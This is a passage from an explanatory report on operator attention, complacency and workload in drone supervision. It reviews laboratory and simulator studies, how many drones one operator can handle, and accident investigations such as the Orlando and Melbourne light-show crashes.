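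Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was doing more and they did not need to interact with it. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Mind wandering was also associated with forgotten position reports. These findings show that attention is hard to sustain, but not that sustaining it is impossible.

Gouraud and colleagues proposed that complacency might cause some of this mind wandering. An operator who trusts the machine has attention to spare and could drift into unrelated thoughts. More reliable automation should then lead to more mind wandering. They tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, using a task unusually close to drone supervision.

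Sixteen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, watched a simulated unmanned aircraft on a radar-like screen. About every 45 seconds, the aircraft met a group of obstacles and the autopilot chose which side to pass. Participants clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre. If the aircraft was about to hit another obstacle, an orange circle appeared and they had to click a button to make it descend. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot made 27 errors in 67 encounters in one session and 5 in the other. Roughly every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been.

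Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating their trust at 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for the other, but they did not report measurably more unrelated thoughts when using it. Unrelated thoughts did increase over time, from 30 per cent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten, a statistically significant rise. The researchers note that complacency may take longer to develop in beginners than their sessions allowed. With 16 participants, they could also have missed a modest effect of reliability.

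If mind wandering depends more on time spent monitoring than on trust in the drone, warning operators against overtrust won't do much to prevent it, and shortening their watches is more promising.

When participants' minds wandered, they rated the task as less demanding, their pupils were slightly smaller and they blinked more, which the researchers interpret as withdrawal from the outside world. The experiment didn't show that mind wandering made people miss collisions, because none of the moments at which the researchers could compare thoughts with actions included a missed collision warning. Overall, participants caught 87 per cent of the errors in the session where errors were frequent and 92 per cent in the session where they were rare. These figures correct for an apparent mistake in the published text, which seems to have swapped the two sessions' results, since it reports an average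 of 23.4 errors caught in the session that had only 5.

The 1993 results would lead us to expect this from people with a single task. The orange circle also helped, but a real drone gives no such warning of a cable it hasn't detected. Having to click about 134 times a session to acknowledge manoeuvres may have helped as well.

### Eye movements and lapses

Asking people about their thoughts interrupts the task, so researchers have looked for signs of inattention in the eyes. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Participants watched the aircraft's speed, height, heading and wing-flap position, which fluctuated constantly. When one changed significantly, they had to judge whether the change was in the same direction as the previous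 one.

The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that people would withdraw from the task during long waits, and used the total time spent on it to study falling vigilance. They found different patterns in the eyes:

| | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between points | Fewer | No clear change |
| Length of each gaze | Longer | Shorter |
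| Blinks | Fewer | More, and longer |
| Eyelids | No clear change | Slightly more closed, though the result was uncertain |

People also responded more slowly after longer waits, but the estimated difference between the shortest and longest waits was only about a quarter of a second. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about 2.4 metres in that time, which would matter only in a close call. People gave no answer in about a tenth of trials. When they did answer, they were right about 90 per cent of the time, and this didn't clearly change with longer waits.

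Response times didn't get worse over the 90 minutes, and if anything improved slightly, so the only evidence of falling vigilance came from eye measurements. A break halfway through may have restored some alertness, and practice could have hidden a decline. Still, the results are a reason to treat withdrawal of attention and tiredness as separate problems. An operator can stop paying attention during a quiet minute early in a flight, when a limit on watch length gives no protection.

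A camera that detected these signs could in theory warn the operator. The researchers trained a computer model to predict from eye movements whether a person's next response would be slow or fast, but it was right at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An alarm this inaccurate would often warn attentive operators and miss many inattentive ones.

### Who is prone to complacency

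If some people are much more prone to complacency than others, a drone organisation could try to avoid hiring them or give them extra supervision. Researchers have used questionnaires to measure this tendency, which they call complacency potential. The original scale, published in 1993, asked about trust in particular technologies, such as cash machines and automatic landing systems. Many studies using it have linked scores to task performance and error detection.

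Merritt and colleagues thought the old scale was out of date, partly because it mentioned video recorders and partly because researchers had come to see complacency as more a matter of monitoring than of trust. They wrote ten new questions and analysed the answers of 475 people recruited online. The questions fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten a workload and the other about the need to monitor the automation.

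To test what the questionnaire answers predicted, the researchers described situations in which a busy person was using automation and asked respondents how often they would check it. Only attitudes to monitoring correlated significantly with how often people said they would check. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so these attitudes accounted for about 18 per cent of the variance. They were also a better predictor than either measures of trust in machines or the old scale alone.

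Merritt and colleagues compared what respondents said about monitoring with what the same respondents said they would do, without having them monitor anything. Someone who likes to appear careful might give careful answers to both. The researchers present this as an initial check and recommend eye tracking as stronger evidence. Employers would have little reason to choose operators by the new scale until someone shows that it predicts missed failures. Applicants for a drone job would also have a motive to say that they always check.

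### Applying the results to real flights

These experiments differ most from a drone flight in how often failures occur. The table compares the experiments' failure rates with the rough rate in the EU-OSHA paper.

| Setting | Failures or changes to catch, per hour |
|---|---|
| *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* | about 100 |
| *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, less reliable autopilot | about 32 |
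| *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, more reliable autopilot | 6 |
| *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* | 2 |
| Drones in general, EU-OSHA | 0.001 |

Even the experiment with a single failure had a failure rate 2,000 times higher than the drone figure. The drone figure leaves out events that aren't failures, so the real gap is smaller, but it is probably still large. Researchers have little choice but to use higher failure rates, because at one failure per 1,000 hours, they would have to pay people to supervise about 100,000 hours of flight to observe 100 failures.

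Because failures are so frequent in these experiments, the results probably underestimate how often operators miss them in practice. Participants also know that researchers are watching them and have usually set up something for them to find, whereas an operator on a routine flight may not expect anything to go wrong.

Other differences could make people perform worse in the laboratory than they would at work. Nobody gets hurt if a volunteer misses a simulated malfunction. As in the sampling example, someone with little to lose should look less often, so some of what researchers measured may have been a sensible response to low stakes. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory findings don't always carry over to real work, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate with their knowledge of the situation and of procedures. The participants in the 1993 experiments weren't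 pilots, and those in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* had never used the simulator before.

These influences have opposing effects and nobody has measured their sizes, so a drone organisation shouldn't use a laboratory miss rate in its own risk calculation. Comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too, which suggests that the effect of competing tasks isn't limited to beginners. The rise in mind wandering over 50 minutes comes from a sample of 16 people, but it agrees with earlier research on long tasks.

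Most of these sessions lasted between 30 and 90 minutes, about as long as one or two drone flights. They can show what happens within a flight, but not how a year of uneventful flights affects an operator's habits.

The response was also easy in these experiments. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, one click sent the aircraft safely below the obstacle. An operator whose drone has lost its position has a much harder job, and may notice the fault in time but still lose the aircraft.

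## Simulator experiments with drone operators

In a drone simulator, software flies the aircraft while people check camera pictures, answer messages and deal with faults. Like laboratory studies, experiments with these simulators find that attention and accuracy fall during long missions. They give weaker evidence that automation makes drone operators complacent.

### Two hours with four drones

In 2019, researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an experiment in which 131 psychology students supervised four simulated military drones for two hours. The software planned and flew the routes. About twice a minute the students had a task, such as answering a message or clicking on an unidentified aircraft, but their main job was to check pictures from the drones.

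For some pictures, the students had 30 seconds to count green diamonds among other green shapes. For others, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had marked the enemy tanks correctly. The tank task was harder because friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape and gun length. For every picture, the software recommended an answer, which the student confirmed or changed. The researchers randomly assigned 67 students to software that was right 86.7 per cent of the time and 64 to software that was right 60 per cent of the time. Over the session, the better software gave about 16 wrong recommendations and the worse software about 48.

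Students with the better software were more accurate on both tasks. The table shows, in standard deviations, how accuracy on the tank pictures changed from the first 15 minutes. A minus sign means the students did worse. Researchers usually call a change of 0.8 large.

| Minutes into the session | Better software | Worse software |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
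| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the worse software, accuracy at telling the tanks apart held up for 45 minutes, fell for an hour and then recovered. The students may have made a last effort because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Accuracy at counting diamonds went up and down in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. Spotting a thin cable in a camera image is probably more like telling the tanks apart than counting diamonds.

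In standard vigilance tasks, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. Having several things to do may have delayed the decline in the Florida experiment. Drone organisations still shouldn't treat 45 minutes as a safe limit, because performance in a four-hour US Army simulation began to fall after 15 minutes. The Florida students also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes, whichever software they used, and an unopened picture is closer to a missed intervention than a wrong answer is.

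On the tank pictures, students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as they tired, although the researchers had expected them to save effort by accepting more. A perfect student would have confirmed 86.7 per cent of the better software's recommendations and 60 per cent of the worse software's. The students tended to confirm too many at first and too few by the end, especially with the worse software. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice felt like an extra task, which tired students dropped by ignoring the advice. Warning these students in the second hour not to trust the software too much might have made them less accurate.

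However, confirming a recommendation counts the same whether a student studied the picture and agreed with the software or clicked without looking. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a vigilance decrement in drone work than of complacency.

### A test that found no complacency

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested directly for complacency. Its 32 participants, half of them pilots of crewed aircraft, each supervised one simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes. Software followed the route for half of the participants, and the rest clicked buttons to set each heading and height. Participants also had to report nearby aircraft.

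The engine or the heading control failed four times during the flight. Each time, a number on the screen turned red, and the participant could fix the fault by pressing a "recovery" button. Half the participants also heard an alarm with each failure and engine noise throughout the flight.

Williams expected people with the automated route to respond more slowly to failures and perhaps to miss more aircraft, but found no significant evidence of either. Sound seemed to matter more, as four of the 16 people without it took more than five seconds to respond to an engine failure, compared with none of the 16 who had it. Williams reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.033), but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives p ≈ 0.10.

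The alarm may also have discouraged pilots from acting early. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the aircraft drifting off its heading and pressed the button before the number turned red, but none of the eight pilots with an alarm did. Some participants had clearly seen the drift, because they moved the cursor to the button and then waited for the warning. On a real drone, waiting like this would use up time that the operator might need.

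Several differences could explain why Williams found no complacency when the 1993 laboratory experiments did.

| | 1993 experiments | Williams | Florida experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 non-pilots | 16 pilots and 16 non-pilots | 131 students |
| Length | Four half-hour sessions | About 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Other work | Tracking a target, managing fuel | Reporting other aircraft, judging directions; half also steered | Messages, warning lights, unidentified aircraft |
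| What went wrong | The software missed engine malfunctions | The engine or heading control failed | The software recommended a wrong answer |
| Warning | None | A red number, for half also an alarm | None |

The warnings are probably the main reason. In Williams's simulator, unlike in 1993, someone who had stopped checking the engine could still do well by responding to the red number. The result is reassuring about dangers that set off a warning, such as a low battery, but it has little bearing on a cable the sensors haven't detected.

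Williams wondered whether the flight was too short to produce complacency, but noted that a 1993 study had found it after only 20 minutes. The task may also have been too simple. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. If one of the 16 people who steered and five of the 16 with the automated route had responded late, the difference would not have been significant on the test Williams used (p ≈ 0.07).

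Several of the non-pilots who steered for themselves never corrected a heading that would take the aircraft 0.8 miles wide of its first turning point, while every pilot corrected it. Williams doubted that only the pilots had noticed the error. Flight training may have taught the pilots that such an error needs correcting, or people who become pilots may be more particular to begin with.

### Boredom on long missions

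In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Overall, the participants spent almost half the time distracted.

*Driving drones can be a drag*, the university's own account of the experiment in MIT News, describes how each participant sent four drones to search for targets, used a colour code to label the targets hostile or friendly, and fired on the hostile ones. The researchers filmed the participants, and distracted ones checked their phones, read books or got up for snacks. The simulation required input 5 per cent of the time, but most participants interacted with it for 11 per cent, apparently because they wanted more to do.

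The best performer spent most of the session paying attention. The second best scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. This participant regularly switched attention back to the drones and so helped the automation when necessary. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

The experiment doesn't support MIT News's conclusion that people performed better with a little distraction. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be distracted, and the person with the highest score also paid the most attention. A more cautious reading is that some people can be distracted for long periods with little harm if they look back often enough and events don't need an immediate response.

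An invented example shows how much the risk of looking away depends on the events an operator might miss. Two operators each look away for a third of the time. One repeatedly watches for four minutes and looks away for two, while the other watches for 20 seconds and looks away for ten. The table gives the chance that an event begins and the time to respond runs out while the operator is still looking away.

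| Time the event allows | Four minutes watching, two away | 20 seconds watching, 10 away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 32% | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Frequent switching protects this operator against slow events but only partly against fast ones. An employer could try to teach the habit, but a separate trial would be needed to test whether that works, and someone absorbed in a phone call may forget to look back.

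Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over the four hours, but they generally responded faster. Practice may have made up for the loss of attention. A manager who measured only reaction times might therefore conclude that the operators were as attentive as ever.

The researchers also looked for personality traits that might help choose operators. According to MIT News, conscientiousness was common among the top performers. Mary Cummings, the engineer whose team ran the experiment, suggested that such people may suit boring jobs but might hesitate to fire a weapon. In the Florida experiment, with 131 participants, no personality trait predicted performance, so hiring by personality test has little support.

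### Trust and failure

None of the participants described so far supervised drones for a living. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators, who had about six years' experience on average. During a one-hour mission in the Army's simulator, the operators searched for a person in a busy civilian area. A detection aid also alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to check whether each vehicle was there. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half.

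The researchers wanted to change how much the operators trusted the aid, so that they could use the method in later work, but their main measures, two established trust questionnaires, showed no difference between the groups. The operators did notice that the better aid was more consistent, and those who had it agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when unsure. Perhaps an hour is too short to change the trust of someone with hundreds of flying hours. The study was also small because the pandemic stopped the researchers from recruiting the planned 34 people.

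Wilson and colleagues also report that the most tired operators trusted the accurate aid more than the others did, and the inaccurate aid less. This would fit the Florida finding that tired students gave up on unreliable software. But the study had 22 participants, so dividing them by both fatigue and aid leaves fewer than four per group on average, and all of them took part in the evening after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The published results cover trust but not how many vehicles the operators missed.

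Too little trust can also be dangerous. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Army operators who turn down a highly reliable automatic landing system and land the drone by hand, which involves a long checklist and more chances for error. Training that aims only to make operators more suspicious of automation could encourage this.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) examines what happens to the rest of an operator's work when automation fails. Twenty students in Beijing used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while software watched the gauges, tuned the radios and managed the fuel. In each six-minute trial, up to three of these automated functions failed for up to three separate minutes, and the students had to do the work themselves. The analysis covers 19 of the students.

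More failures made the students worse at keeping the crosshair on target. They also reported a heavier workload and less trust, though trust dropped little more once failures reached a moderate level. Eye tracking showed that their attention moved from the crosshair to the functions that had failed. A drone operator who handles one fault well may therefore fly worse or overlook something else while doing so.

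The students took a general multitasking test, not a drone simulation. They had just practised every task by hand, and in the worst trials the automation was broken half the time. The results are therefore useful for understanding how people cope with failures they expect, but they reveal little about how well people notice a rare one. The paper also cites a simulated lunar landing in which pilots identified failures better as failures became more frequent, which is another reason to expect worse performance on routine flights, where failures are rare.

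Its statistical model suggests that failures raised workload partly by reducing trust, and the paper recommends increasing operators' trust through training and design. This could backfire if operators who trust the automation more also check it less. The experiment did not test whether raising trust keeps people attentive.

### From too little to do to too much

Giving a bored operator more drones fills idle time and, up to a point, may keep the operator engaged. But with enough drones, two will need help at the same time, and even a perfectly attentive operator will reach one of them late.

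*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes the design of a screen for supervising several search drones. Twenty-six students watched recordings of simulated missions in which the drones' software changed the flight plan and displayed its reasons. In one recording, the software mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened together, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check them all, even though they only had to watch.

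The designers responded by showing a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence in its decision was low. This gives the operator less to read, but would make the software's high-confidence mistakes easier to overlook.

Robotics researchers use two quantities to estimate how many drones one person can serve. Neglect time is how long the operator can safely leave one drone alone. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check that drone and deal with whatever it needs. Suppose the operator visits *N* drones in turn. Each drone has to wait while the operator serves the other *N* − 1, and that wait must be no longer than its neglect time:

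(*N* − 1) × interaction time ≤ neglect time

Rearranging gives

largest number of drones = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

rounded down to a whole number. If a drone can safely fly alone for 10 minutes and each visit takes 2 minutes, one person can serve 1 + 10 ÷ 2 = 6 drones.

Six is an upper limit that leaves no time for anything else. If the operator also needs 30 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, the limit becomes (10 + 2) ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 4.8, which means four drones. Lapses of attention also use up time. Even ignoring recall time, an operator with six drones who takes a two-minute phone call will leave one of them alone for 12 minutes, two minutes too long. With five drones, the same call would leave a drone alone for at most 10 minutes, which is within the limit.

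The formula also assumes that the drones take turns needing help. In the next table, each drone needs help at random moments instead, but still for one-sixth of the time.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Chance that two or more need help at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 4 | 67% | 13% |
| 6 | 100% | 26% |

An operator with one drone is idle for five-sixths of the flight, and the main danger is that their attention drifts. With six drones there is no idle time, and the main danger is that drones queue for the operator's help. The real queue would be worse than the table suggests, because a drone that has to wait is still waiting when the next one needs help. Some number in between may keep the operator occupied without overloading them, but it will vary with the flight.

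Neglect time depends on the hazard as well as the drone. An operator may be able to leave a drone alone for ten minutes over an empty field, but in the earlier example of a cable the sensors missed, the operator had about 4.5 seconds to notice it. At that neglect time, the formula gives one drone per operator, and even that drone needs constant watching. Using the average neglect time would hide the moments when inattention is most dangerous.

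### Better displays and larger fleets

In a study of five experienced military operators, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) found that a better display can shorten interaction time (*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*). At first, each operator checked the condition of five simulated drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. They could see only one drone's readings at a time, and each check took five minutes, so each drone went about 20 minutes between checks. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found the work exhausting in less than an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

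The researchers then showed all the drones' readings together and marked the abnormal ones. A check now took two minutes, and the operators spotted most faults early, in about five seconds on average. They did equally well with ten drones. However, they were no quicker than before at finding what had caused a fault or at noticing that a drone had left its route.

With a neglect time of ten minutes, shortening each check from five minutes to two raises the number of drones the formula says one operator can handle from three to six. These operators managed ten because the formula assumes that operators discover problems only when they visit a drone, whereas the new display marked faults between visits. Practice may also have helped, since the same five people tried each version in turn, at least a month apart, but the redesigned screen brought an improvement that their years of experience had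 not.

Porat and colleagues eventually concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control the missions and cameras of only three. Teams generally did better than one person with the same number of drones, except when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a single operator then didn't need to coordinate with anyone.

### ASSURE's models of one supervisor and many drones

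ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA, studied much larger fleets in its project A26. US rules for small drones barred one person from flying several at once, and the FAA wanted to know what it would take to relax them. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes a model in which one supervisor watches up to 100 delivery drones, each on its own trip. In a second model, up to 11 drones work together to light and watch a controlled fire along a ridge.

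Both models used simulated supervisors. ASSURE had planned an experiment with people but dropped it in 2021, partly because no suitable system was available, and did more modelling instead. The models estimate workload and contain no data on missed faults.

ASSURE found that the number of drones was a main driver of workload, and that one person could supervise more drones with less work if the aircraft handled unexpected events themselves. The delivery drones fly separately, so each needs little supervision. The fire drones need much more coordination, and in that model the supervisor was often overloaded with as few as four. Judging by experience in the field, ASSURE thought the model probably overestimated the workload. The project's main findings don't include a safe maximum number of drones for either job.

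Shift length, working periods and breaks made no significant difference to workload in the delivery model. This doesn't show that breaks are useless, because the model didn't include any decline in the supervisor's performance during a shift that a break could reverse. Real people's performance can decline over time, as the Florida students' did.

The treatment of mind wandering has a similar weakness. The researchers programmed each episode to last 30 seconds or two minutes, cut workload by 10 per cent and slow the supervisor's scanning of the drones. The effect on workload was smaller than they expected, but workload is a poor measure of this danger because it falls when a supervisor stops paying attention and neglects the job.

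ASSURE's most practical ideas concern staffing. Industry experts told the researchers that each drone would have about one unexpected event a week, and that the software would handle most of them. At that rate, a company with 7,000 drones would have about 1,000 events a day. ASSURE proposes a specialist who takes over any drone in trouble so that the other supervisors can keep watching the rest. It also proposes a "watch supervisor" who looks out for distracted colleagues. These administrative controls don't rely on distracted people noticing their own lapses.

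In the models, handing a drone to the specialist added the least to the supervisor's workload, and in some emergencies reduced it. But the specialist would take over an aircraft they hadn't been watching, which risks the out-of-the-loop problem. ASSURE did not model the specialist's work and says these handovers need further study.

ASSURE suggests that in training, learning to recognise and judge critical situations may matter more than memorising facts beyond what the job requires. It had little direct evidence. Its review of about 100 papers found no field studies of drones flying the kinds of missions companies plan, and very few that measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. Participants generally had no drone certificate or other aviation experience. ASSURE therefore wants all its models' predictions checked in experiments with real drones and supervisors trained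 for the job.

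## Accident reports and operators' own accounts

Unlike most simulator studies, accident investigations deal with working crews and real crashes. In the civil accidents described here, investigators found a wrong setting, missing information, or a crew that saw the trouble and couldn't stop it more often than they found a crew that had a warning and time to act but wasn't watching. If inattention is a major cause of accidents, investigators should often find crews that weren't watching.

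### Military mishap counts

In 2005, Anthony Tvaryanas and two colleagues at the US Air Force published a widely cited review of 221 American military drone mishaps from a ten-year period. They found human causes in about 60 per cent of them. The pattern of operators' errors differed between the Air Force, the Army and the Navy.

The team used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: what the operator did, the conditions behind it, supervision, and the wider organisation. A mishap can therefore have a "human cause" because a manager approved a bad procedure, even if the operator watched the flight throughout. As far as the investigators could tell, the share due to inattention must be smaller than 60 per cent, and it may be much smaller.

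In *Birds of Prey*, Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) examined mishaps involving the Air Force's Predator, a large armed drone. Human error played a part in 80 per cent of recent mishaps. Investigators often cited "channelized attention", which means concentrating so hard on one thing that others go unnoticed. This is a form of inattention to the flight, but boredom doesn't cause it, and having a colleague take over part of the work may help more than a rest break. Almost half of the mishaps also involved interface problems, so the screen may have made the fault hard for some crews to see.

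The rise from 60 to 80 per cent doesn't mean that operators got worse. The two figures cover different aircraft, and the human share also rises when machines improve. Suppose a fleet has 60 mishaps with human causes and 40 with purely mechanical ones. If engineers cut the mechanical mishaps to 15, the human share becomes

60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 80 per cent

although the operators make exactly as many mistakes as before.

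An earlier review for the FAA found human factors in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the type of military drone. For most types, electrical or mechanical failure was the more common cause. The reviewer classified the accidents partly by relying on safety staff's opinions and personal judgement, so other analysts might have classified them differently. Nullmeyer and colleagues noted that analysts had identified different causes from the same accident data for the same aircraft.

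Counts of causes also don't show which failures tend to occur together. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, looked for such patterns in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. A pattern would be more useful to an employer than a count. If lapses of attention usually follow a confusing display, the employer should fix the display, and if they usually follow long shifts, it should shorten them.

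Another military analysis compared the Predator with the larger Reaper, which crews flew from the same type of ground control station. It found no statistically significant difference in human error, and suggested basing human performance requirements on the control station instead of the aircraft. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that human error was the same for both aircraft. But if control stations do matter that much, percentages from military crews may not apply to a surveyor using a hand controller.

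### Losing sight of the aircraft

On 14 November 2019, an inspection company flew a 6-kilogram quadcopter beneath a gas-export jetty near Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea. *Inspection UAS Collides with PNG LNG Export Jetty* (2021), by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes the official investigation. The pilot and a technical assistant worked from a boat about 100 metres away, each with a controller and a screen. They had stood on the deck the day before, but this time they moved into the air-conditioned wheelhouse to stop the screens overheating.

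The boat rocked, and the pilot lost sight of the drone. He stopped manoeuvring and moved across the wheelhouse to find it again, but it had hit one of the jetty's pylons by the time he could see it. He said he might have knocked a control stick on the way. The flight data fit this explanation. The drone was less than half a metre from the pylon, with the sticks in neutral, when the right stick suddenly moved fully to the right. The recording ended less than half a second later.

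Of the civil accidents described here, this one is the closest to a case of harm caused by not watching the drone. But the pilot knew he had lost sight of it and was trying to correct that, so his mind hadn't wandered. He was flying by hand, so trust in an automated route doesn't explain the crash. He had more than 400 hours of drone experience. The drone's obstacle sensing may have been inactive because it was so close to the water.

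The crew could have prevented the crash when they chose where to stand, but nobody could have reacted in the half-second after the stick moved. The investigators thought that flying from the cabin created a high risk of losing sight of the drone. They also found that the assistant wasn't acting as an observer, although the rules required one. An employer can control both where the crew stands and whether someone acts as observer before a flight.

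### Errors made before take-off

At a light show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, software flew hundreds of small drones along separate paths while a pilot watched the aircraft and their readings. As the drones moved into their first formation, some collided and fell. One, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him.

Just before the show, about five of the 500 drones wouldn't accept their launch data, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The crew got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the start, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. The company, Sky Elements, later proposed more time on site to reduce time pressure.

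The board's final findings, which WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports, identify several wrong settings.

| Setting | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the show | About 5 metres from its intended place | The software gave drones the wrong paths, and several crossed during take-off |
| Adjustment of the centre | Reached only 498 of the 500 drones | Two drones had different positions from the rest |
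| Heading | Rotated by about 7 degrees | The show moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators |
| Buffer of the geofence, the software boundary around the show | 5 metres instead of the company's new standard of 1 metre | A smaller safety area |

An error of 7 degrees may look harmless on a laptop, but its effect grows with distance. Rotating a show moves each point by

2 × distance from the pivot × sin(½ × angle)

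so 7 degrees moves a drone 150 metres from the pivot by about 18 metres.

According to WDBO, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for someone else to check critical settings before launch. The company had changed its geofence standard 12 days earlier, and the pilot hadn't updated the laptop.

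Closer attention during the flight would probably have made little difference. The drones visibly failed to rise in even layers, but they collided as soon as they moved into formation. The pilot kept monitoring the rest and let the show finish, because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely. A second person checking the settings before the flight would have been much more likely to prevent the injury. Sky Elements has since introduced such a check, more set-up time and more training, but nobody has published figures on how well these measures work.

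A British accident from 2017 is harder to classify. A drone flying itself around a construction site in Kent struck a crane. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the pilot had flown the same programmed mission before and hadn't taken a new crane into account (AAIB, 2018). That is a planning error, but it could also be an effect of complacency, if earlier successes had led the pilot to check the site less carefully. Or perhaps nobody had told the pilot about the crane. In any of these cases, the pilot might have prevented the collision by looking up at the right moment, but walking around the site before take-off might also have prevented it.

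Tiredness and distraction can also cause errors on the ground. In June 2022, a drone filming the Henley Royal Regatta gave a low-battery warning at a height of 50 metres. It lost power on the way back and fell onto a boat without injuring anyone. The AAIB found that the pilot couldn't recall checking the battery voltage before take-off, and that the warning was set to trigger at a lower voltage than the manufacturer recommended.

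CHIRP, a British charity that runs a confidential safety-reporting programme, adds that this was the sixth flight on the same batteries, twice as many as the pilot had intended. He suggested that he may have been tired, and distracted by wanting to film as many races as possible. In its risk assessment, the drone organisation had classed a loss of battery power as potentially catastrophic and the risk as unacceptable. It then reduced the rating to "Low Risk", partly because the pilot would check the voltage before each flight. The lower rating therefore depended partly on a busy and possibly tired person remembering the check every time.

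Another British battery failure occurred in December 2022, when a drone surveying a housing development in Lancashire suddenly lost power and began to land automatically. It then behaved erratically and struck and injured a person who had nothing to do with the flight. The investigators couldn't determine why, according to AAIB (2023). They thought it might have been possible to notice how fast the battery was draining during the flight control checks and call off the flight, but they did not find that the pilot had overlooked an obvious warning.

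### Missing information

The pilot was watching when a drone light show before a football match in Melbourne's Docklands went wrong on 14 July 2023. Of the 500 drones that took off over Victoria Harbour, 427 ended up in the water. Errors appeared on the control computer within 30 seconds, according to DroneXL (2025), and at times the wind was twice the drones' limit of 8 metres per second. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so the force on the drones was then about four times what it would have been at the limit.

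The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation summary, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, describes how the pilot saw soon after launch that drones were out of position, both by eye and from errors on the screen. The swarm still began moving automatically towards the show area. The pilot then put the drones into a hold, but more of them drifted, collided and fell.

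The pilot had noticed the problem but didn't know how strong the wind was. Investigators concluded that the pilot was unaware that the software could show the wind speed affecting the drones, according to Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*. The crew could also have measured the wind with a weather drone, an option the company had added to its wind management plan a month earlier. But the company hadn't updated the crew's operating procedures, so nothing prompted them to use one, the ATSB found in *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*.

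ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) draws lessons about checklists and about knowing everything the system can do. An hour of training on the software, or one more line on a checklist, might have kept the drones on the ground. The accident is therefore good evidence for training and procedures as a remedy for ignorance, but not for inattention. Active alerting, in which the system warns the crew of a danger, would help even someone who didn't know that the wind reading existed.

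A police drone over Poole, in southern England, gave its pilot even less information. In November 2020, a battery disconnected and caused a partial power failure. The drone drifted out of sight, lost contact and hit a house while landing automatically. The investigators blamed the user manual and a lack of information about the drone's condition, according to AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022). The screen didn't show the fault, so watching it more closely wouldn't have helped.

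### Taking control back

Crews can also notice a fault in time and still lose the aircraft. In December 2019, a large DJI drone began an automated survey of a British construction site. About 20 metres up, a GPS and compass error switched it to attitude mode, so the pilot had to fly it by hand. DroneDJ (2020) reports that the pilot and an observer frantically tried to start the automatic return. The drone drifted out of sight and crashed in a residential neighbourhood.

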